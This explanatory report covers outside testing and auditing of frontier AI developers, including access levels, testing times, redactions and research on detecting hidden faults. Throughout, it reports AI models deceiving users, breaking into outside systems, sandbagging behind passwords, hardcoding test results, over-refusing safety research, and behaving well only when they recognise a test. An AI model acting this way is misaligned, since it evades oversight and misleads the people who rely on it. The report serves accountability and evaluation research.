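# How AI companies limit outside access to damaging evidence, and what audit rights can change

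## Who can check an AI company from outside, and what they need to see

In an outside examination, people who don't work for an AI company test its models and review how it handles safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others build the most capable general-purpose models. They test these models themselves for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving a user. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and what risks it carries. Outsiders can confirm little of a system card because the company holds the test results, the logs and the earlier versions of the model, and employs the people who know what went wrong during development.

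*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons for not leaving the checking of AI systems to their developers. A developer cannot foresee every risk of a new system, and it has a conflict of interest when deciding whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Outside testers from the British and US governments have identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

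Outside checks became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and similar incidents came to light. Apollo Research (2026) argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in by their usual method of testing the finished model shortly before release, because it arose much earlier in development.

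### How outsiders get in

An outsider may come by invitation, under a contract, as a customer of the public product, or with the force of law.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they need a developer's permission to test its models. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers still decided whether to give outsiders this kind of access. Even the British institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, had no right to demand it.

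METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception, work under contract. Both are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo at 15 to 20. The parties to each contract privately negotiate its scope, the evaluator's access and the right to publish, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Evaluators also want companies to hire them again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with them. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies.

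Commercial auditors also work under contract, and the company they examine usually pays them. They have long certified the ordinary computer security of large firms against published standards such as ISO 27001. They have much less experience with problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's internals from theft. Consulting firms are now entering the field too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company.

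Most independent academics have no special arrangement with the company. They use the public product or its API (the interface through which other programs send requests to the model), under the same terms of use as any other customer.

Journalists depend on people who are willing to talk. In October 2026, Reuters reported that arguments over trade secrets had led to disputes and redactions between developers and evaluators, citing an unnamed person familiar with the discussions. NDTV ran the story as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers cannot check such a source, but they may have no other way to learn the terms of a private agreement.

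Courts and some regulators can compel a company to hand over evidence. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI presumably holds most of the records that would prove or refute this allegation. Lawsuits also tend to come after the harm, so they are a poor way to decide whether a model is fit for release.

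### What there is to see

Evaluators classify their access to a model as black-box, white-box or grey-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) and its activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes a particular input). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have written.

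Papers define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the chain of thought in black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues do not. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and developers often hide or summarise it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" to describe the position of a firm that runs another company's model and holds its own logs.

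| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Chain of thought, output probabilities, some activations | Weights, architecture, all activations |
| Charnock and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with chain of thought | Output probabilities, some activations | All activations, and the ability to train the model further |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Inputs, outputs and outward behaviour | Logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but no internals | Weights, saved versions, training data |

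An evaluator who reports "black-box access" may or may not have read the model's reasoning. The stricter usage at least distinguishes these cases, because it limits "black-box" to outputs alone and counts access to the chain of thought as "grey-box".

Models also change during training. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training, and a test of the last checkpoint is weak evidence of how an earlier one behaved. Much of the other evidence that matters is outside the model. It includes raw records, which are unedited transcripts, chains of thought, logs, and training or test data, rather than summaries of them. Interviews with employees are also useful because "they tell you what you're missing," as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be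 enough* (2026).

What an investigator can conclude about an AI system depends on what they can access, as a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun shows. A financial firm runs an AI assistant on another company's model, and the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can trace the prompts and the assistant's actions in its own logs, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who arrives afterwards has a public duty to find the cause but has only the harmful outputs, so it has to infer the cause by experiment and ends with a less certain answer than either company. To see more, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation, and no standard procedure exists for getting it.

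An evaluation measures some property of a model or its developer, such as how often the model succeeds at a hacking task. An audit is narrower and checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, such as whether the developer monitored its agents as it promised in its safety policy.

People have sometimes called outside testing of AI models an audit when it was more limited. In the first half of 2023, METR, then named ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Some observers took METR for an auditor, and on 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes of METR published a correction saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. The work was an informal pilot or a research collaboration under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR had no right to disclose its findings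 outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy. In the case of GPT-4, METR could not train the model further and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

That had changed by the end of 2025. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR read the report unredacted and could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The disclaimer is still useful as a list of what an outside check can lack and yet look like oversight.

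### From a log to a public report

Suppose an AI agent sends messages during training to a computer it has no permission to contact, and the developer's monitoring system logs them. The public will learn of this only if the log is preserved, reaches someone outside the company, and is published.

The traces closest to an event, such as the activations and the full text in the model's context when it acted, exist only briefly, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely store them. Logs last longer, but only as long as the developer keeps them.

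The developer then chooses who the evaluators are, which model they examine and when. An evaluator who arrives a week before release to test the final checkpoint will probably never test the agent that misbehaved months earlier. Even with the right checkpoint, an evaluator who sees only outputs will miss any explanation the agent wrote in its chain of thought for sending the messages. The developer can also choose whether to hand over the whole log, a selection or a summary, and someone who has only the summary can't tell what it leaves out.

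An outsider whom the developer turns away can still test the public product, but this is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released model's safeguards can mask what it is able to do, and that request limits can leave an evaluator with too few results for a sound statistical conclusion. The terms of use may also forbid the probing needed to reproduce the behaviour.

Even if the evaluator gets the log and writes about it, the contract may give the developer pre-publication review, a right to read, comment on, alter or approve the text before anyone else sees it. That may include a right to demand redactions, the removal of particular material. A researcher at the developer might also use the log to study the incident and write a paper, in which case the company decides through internal review whether to release it.

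Even when a finding is approved for publication, the system card may cover the outside work in one sentence, without describing the method. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming who carried them out, so readers have nobody to ask for details. The report may also appear after the model is already on sale, too late to affect the decision to release it.

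The log can fail to reach the public even if none of these steps is an outright refusal. Six of them are retention of the log, the choice of evaluator and date, depth of access, release of the raw record, the contract, and publication. If the log had an 80% chance of passing each one, and the chances were independent, it would reach the public about one time in four. These figures are invented, and real chances are surely not independent, since a developer that is open at one step is likely to be open at others. But they show why arguing over a single restriction tends to understate the combined effect of all of them.

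### What a restriction takes away

A restriction can remove a finding from the report, such as the fact that the agent contacted the outside computer. It can also leave the finding in but keep the log private, so that readers have to take the evaluator's word. Or it can hide the fact that anything is missing. This does the most harm, because readers who don't know about a gap can't allow for it and will take silence for a clean result.

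Contracts can treat the three separately. According to NDTV, the terms Anthropic announced for METR in October 2026 do not let Anthropic veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. Apollo Research (2026), in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, reported a similar safeguard at OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Such a clause protects readers from mistaking a narrow inquiry for a broad one, but it doesn't let the evaluator see anything more.

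Restricting access is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, because a company with a spotless record would also withhold instructions for making a pathogen, its customers' data and training methods that rivals would like to copy. Anthropic (2026) explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold some information.

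Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but judge that this doesn't come close to explaining how little developers report. Several of them work for organisations that carry out outside assessments or campaign for more of them, so they have an interest in the answer, but they have also seen more of these arrangements from the inside than most critics have. We would learn more from what kind of material developers remove than from how much. There is an innocent explanation for removing passwords and laboratory protocols, but it is harder to excuse removing failures that would be of no use to any rival or criminal. An outsider can see the difference only if somebody independent has read the whole text and is free to describe what kind of material the developer took out. Even then, showing intent requires separate evidence, such as an internal message that gives embarrassment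 as the reason for a cut.

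## Choosing the evaluator, the model and the time allowed

Before outside testing begins, the developer decides who will test the model, which version they will get, how many requests they may send and when they must finish. It may also decide not to invite anyone. These choices can prevent damaging findings from being made, so the developer never has to redact them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in 2025. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5, though one of them, Microsoft, is a major investor in the company. Google DeepMind and xAI reported outside testing but didn't name the testers. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta has since used an outside tester, as Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models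 Apollo had assessed by May 2026.

### Who tests, and what they test

Evaluators specialise, so a developer that chooses the evaluator also largely chooses what gets tested. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology and biosecurity, while Apollo tests for deception. A developer that invited only SecureBio could publish a thorough and honest outside report that doesn't cover deception.

Some developers let evaluators decide what to test. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute could test the model for misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend) at its own discretion. The institute chose to test whether the model would sabotage research on AI safety. Another evaluator, Andon Labs, tested how well the model could run a simulated vending-machine business. Opus 4.6 set a record, but it also lied to customers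 about refunds and tried to fix prices with its competitors. Andon reported this behavior, and Anthropic included it in the system card. If their agreement had limited Andon to reporting profit figures, readers would not have learned about the lies.

The version tested matters too, because later training can remove a fault or introduce one. The institute worked mainly on an early version of Opus 4.6, and later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the candidates for release. Without such later checks, readers can't tell whether the released model behaves like the one tested.

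Developers also cap the number of requests. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators get higher limits than ordinary customers, but are still limited. In the summer of 2026, evaluators complained to Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly used up its allowance.

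### How long they get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most useful list of testing times. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures need some caution. In the table below, the two rows on Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card and the rest from miclchen.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
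|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week, from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days, from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
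| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint on 24 January |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2 to 9 April |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Every evaluation time stated in the table is shorter. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 came closest, at roughly 15 working days, and the institute's three days on Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of the 20 days.

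Longer tests may exist. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous access for an outsider was between three and five weeks, and xAI claimed more than five. Neither company named the evaluators, so outsiders can't confirm these figures with them. Many developers publish no testing times, so the table can't show what is typical. But it is consistent with what some evaluators told Axios, that they now sometimes get days where they used to get weeks.

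The period an evaluator has access to a model can also be longer than the time it spends testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Opus 4.5, and miclchen quotes a description of that week as including at least two to three days of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

### What fits into three days

A short test can be useful, especially when the evaluator returns for each new model. Three days is enough to run existing tests and compare the results with those of earlier models. The institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6 on its tasks. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute had raised these refusals with Anthropic after testing the earlier models, and Anthropic reproduced the problem and tried to fix it. Anthropic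 also measured a large drop in refusals when it tested Opus 4.6 itself with different prompts.

Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. If a model sabotages a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that *n* independent runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose, for example, that the developer allows 20 runs an hour, day and night. After three days and 1,440 clean runs, the model might still sabotage one task in 480. After four weeks of clean runs, that figure would fall to about one in 4,500. The developer could make up for a short window by raising the limit, since ten times as many runs an hour would fit about four weeks of testing into three days.

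More runs don't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations, one real and one a test, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. But it said unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models. The institute therefore warned that the model might act differently if it had a real chance to sabotage research. It also said that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and no risks other than sabotage of safety research.

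The remedy is to build more realistic tests, which takes people and money as well as access to the model. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A week is usually too short for an evaluator to notice that a test has stopped working, design a better one and run it.

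### Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo ran into this problem with the same model. It received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test. (The institute had found such remarks rare. The two groups used different tests and perhaps different checkpoints, which is another reason why the choice of evaluator matters.)

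Apollo gave no formal assessment because it judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time. According to the summary Apollo co-wrote for the system card, its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Apollo's own list of its work also records that it declined to give a formal assessment.

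It is unclear from the summary whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic refused it, so the case doesn't prove that the release date cut the work short. The case is valuable because of what readers were told. Anthropic could have truthfully written that Apollo had tested the model and found no egregious misalignment, and most readers would have taken that for a pass. Apollo deserves credit for being willing to give up a published result, and Anthropic for printing a statement that made its own system card look weaker.

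### Anthropic and the UK institute in September 2026

In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The UK government then cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders, warning that Mythos was substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed before.

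Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without submitting it to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted the company as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

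British officials publicly played the matter down. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point in a letter to a parliamentary committee. But a government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend of the institute losing access to the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language account, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

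The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Politico's report came more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the request was the reason for its decision.

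The evidence is weak that the institute was denied access to Mythos 5.1 as punishment for publishing an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 shortly before the launch. De Zoete also wrote in the letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A restriction on all foreign organisations would explain the institute's exclusion without any retaliation. Whatever the reason, Mythos 5.1 went to its first users without a British test.

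On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In July 2025, a minister answering a parliamentary question about giving the institute statutory powers pointed to existing regulators instead (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

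### Needing the next invitation

An evaluator that can't demand access has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR has acknowledged a similar incentive in its disclosures. Public funding doesn't remove the problem, since the taxpayer-funded UK institute still lost access to a model.

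Chan complained that evaluators' dependence on AI companies leads to short testing windows and limited access. I think this is more plausible than the obvious worry that evaluators will soften their findings. An evaluator that fears losing the next invitation will hesitate to insist on four weeks, or to turn down the work when offered only one week. It can then report honestly on a test that was too weak to find much.

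Developers can object that the final version of a model exists only shortly before release, so more testing time means delay, and every week of delay loses sales and gives rivals a chance to catch up. But testing can start early enough to fit a commercial schedule. OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and METR delivered preliminary results six days before release. Outside tests also take up the time of engineers, who have to set up access and answer questions. Much of that work comes at the start, so it is a better reason to invite fewer evaluators than to give them less time.

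Security is the most serious of the replies. An unreleased model with its safeguards switched off would be valuable to a criminal, and every outside account gives an attacker another way to reach it. This justifies vetting evaluators and monitoring their accounts. It is a weaker reason for a three-day limit, since a longer evaluation would involve the same vetted people using the same connection.

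Whether dependence changes what evaluators report is harder to establish. Apollo's list offers some evidence that criticism doesn't end a relationship. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic still let Apollo test Sonnet 4.5 that September and Opus 4.6 later. Apollo found signs that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately underperforming, and it declined to assess Opus 4.6. After that, its list, which runs to July 2026, added three OpenAI models and one from Meta but none from Anthropic. That could mean Anthropic stopped asking, Apollo was busy or they couldn't agree on enough time. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that it remained interested in working with Apollo. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan announced that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest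 models, the institute published an investigation into an unsanctioned attack by Mythos 5.

These cases show that evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings about companies they depend on. They can't show how often evaluators withhold such findings, because a withheld finding leaves no public trace. Giving the same model and tests to two evaluators, only one of whom needed to be invited again, would provide better evidence. If the dependent evaluator reported milder results across many models, skill or luck would be an unlikely explanation. Evaluators could also publish their plans before they get access, so that readers could see which planned tests were missing from the final report. Developers could disclose whom they invited, whom they turned down and what each had last reported about them. But there are so few evaluators, and so few major releases a year, that this record would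 reveal a tendency to drop critics only if the tendency were strong.

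## How the depth of access changes what an evaluation can find

An evaluator with black-box access finds a rare failure only if it occurs during the test. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails once in 10,000 cases, a thousand trials give only about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 trials. A product that handles ten million requests a day would still produce this failure about a thousand times a day.

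The 3/*n* rule from the previous section follows from this formula. For small *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is close to e^(−*np*), which is about 5% when *np* is 3. So after 30,000 clean trials, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000.

But this is the failure rate under test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative about behaviour outside the settings tested. If a model recognises a share *q* of its tests and behaves well in those, but fails at a rate *p* otherwise, the evaluator sees failures at a rate of (1 − *q*)*p*. A model that recognises 90% of its tests therefore looks ten times safer than it is, and the evaluator needs ten times as many trials to catch it. If it recognises every test, its record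 will look the same as a safe model's. A fault that depends on a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, is also hard to find by sampling because the evaluator may never type the phrase.

Deeper access can let evaluators learn more from each query. For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities can read off a one-in-10,000 chance of the wrong answer without asking 30,000 times. This helps less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it can go wrong in too many ways for the evaluator to add up their probabilities.

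Access to internals might also show whether the model has recognised a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking the model is unreliable, because a question like "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests that the model is in one. The paper instead uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect some property in a model's activations, on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

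### Three levels of access

The EU code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word concretely. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to one of these terms.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
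| Model access | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, the option to switch off safety filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | All activations, further training towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
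| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of its training data, brief statements about internal test results, how well safeguards perform | How the developer ran its internal tests, settings of the deployed product | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
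| Term in the code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The match is their interpretation of the code, based on what companies had publicly reported. They warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. They put white-box access under "more innovative" because they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted it on a closed model by January 2026. They think the leading companies can clearly achieve AL2.

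Even AL1 requires 20 business days, so none of the evaluations timed in the previous section would have qualified for it, however much the evaluators could see.

Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. For example, an evaluator with only black-box access will struggle to find a hidden trigger even with the full training data. But they allow for some trade-offs, such as using output probabilities to partly make up for a short test, because these give steadier results from fewer samples.

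### How far data and compute can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs by training small neural networks, again called probes, to audit other models. They varied the probes' access, data and compute. Access meant which information from the audited model a probe could use. The lowest level included only the model's answer. Higher levels added output scores or probabilities, and then the hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation inside the network), starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries, and compute meant the number of parameters in the probe. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

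| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detecting lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

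A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, a developer that withholds the internals does little harm to an audit of questions like this if it allows plenty of queries.

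In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a substitute close to the real query for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the amount of data and compute used. On average, the output score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input and probably keeps traces of it that later layers lose. Using more queries improved detection up to about 100 per model.

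This is the study's best evidence for deeper access, because nothing else made up for the lack of it. But the gains raise the average score only to about 0.69, which is far from proof of cheating, even considering that the average includes probes with very little data. The test also wouldn't catch a developer that ran a different, better-behaved model on the correct input, since the response would then match the query. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which they don't think is feasible yet.

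For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. In the training examples, the model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied by model. Using only the text of the replies, probes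 scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know the answer when a user with harmful intentions asks a question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for a new form of deception would have an even harder task, with no labelled examples to learn from.

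Two of the study's three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the researchers did not vary access to weights, training data or logs. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. These exchange rates are not reliable enough to write into a contract. The rankings for fairness and manipulation are more dependable because each has a clear explanation. An evaluator can measure the fairness gap from a model's outputs, but for manipulation, a bare yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it.

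### Looking for an unknown fault

The researchers using the probes knew what kind of fault to look for. Auditing games are used to study the harder problem of finding an unknown fault. In these games, one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model. The model exploited flaws in how its answers were scored, and the researchers trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed.

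The result is weak evidence that deeper access helps, because there was only one API team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe had both weights and training data, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more models, with an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write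 many varied scraps of text, which the target model continued outside its usual chat format.

That tool is black-box, and no white-box tool did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. This was partly because the agent made poor use of what it saw. For example, one model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool picked up signals about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

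Several of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the question, but they released the models and the agent so that others can check the results. A developer can't use these results to defend giving auditors only its public product, because the best black-box tools let the auditor write the start of the model's reply or abandon the chat format, which ordinary chat doesn't allow.

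Queries alone can be enough to find a flaw if the model is simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When the researchers gave it the weights of two unflawed networks, it described them barely more accurately than it had from queries alone.

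But these models have only 25 inputs and can't tell when they are being tested. Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small irregularities, though 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A developer could reasonably refuse to act on such a list until somebody had checked it.

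Black-box methods did much worse against models built to defeat them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests, known as sandbagging. One team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and mixed them with honest models that had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified only one of five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones as sandbagging. The sandbagging models escaped black-box detection by imitating a weaker model. Activation probes did better, but the distracting habits set off false alarms.

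Further training worked better. The investigators got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on correct answers to the test questions. A single correct example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Honest models sometimes improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. But to judge how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator mainly needs to see its full ability and doesn't have to know why the model hid it.

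Charnock and colleagues place this kind of training at AL2, which doesn't require the developer to reveal activations. So the most useful access against sandbagging was not the deepest. Taylor and colleagues caution that such training may work less well on models that sandbag on their own than on models built to underperform unless given a password.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research took up the argument for looking inside models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), so that evaluators could understand why a model behaves as it does, as well as how. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, argues that this access is more urgent because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use and adapt its behaviour.

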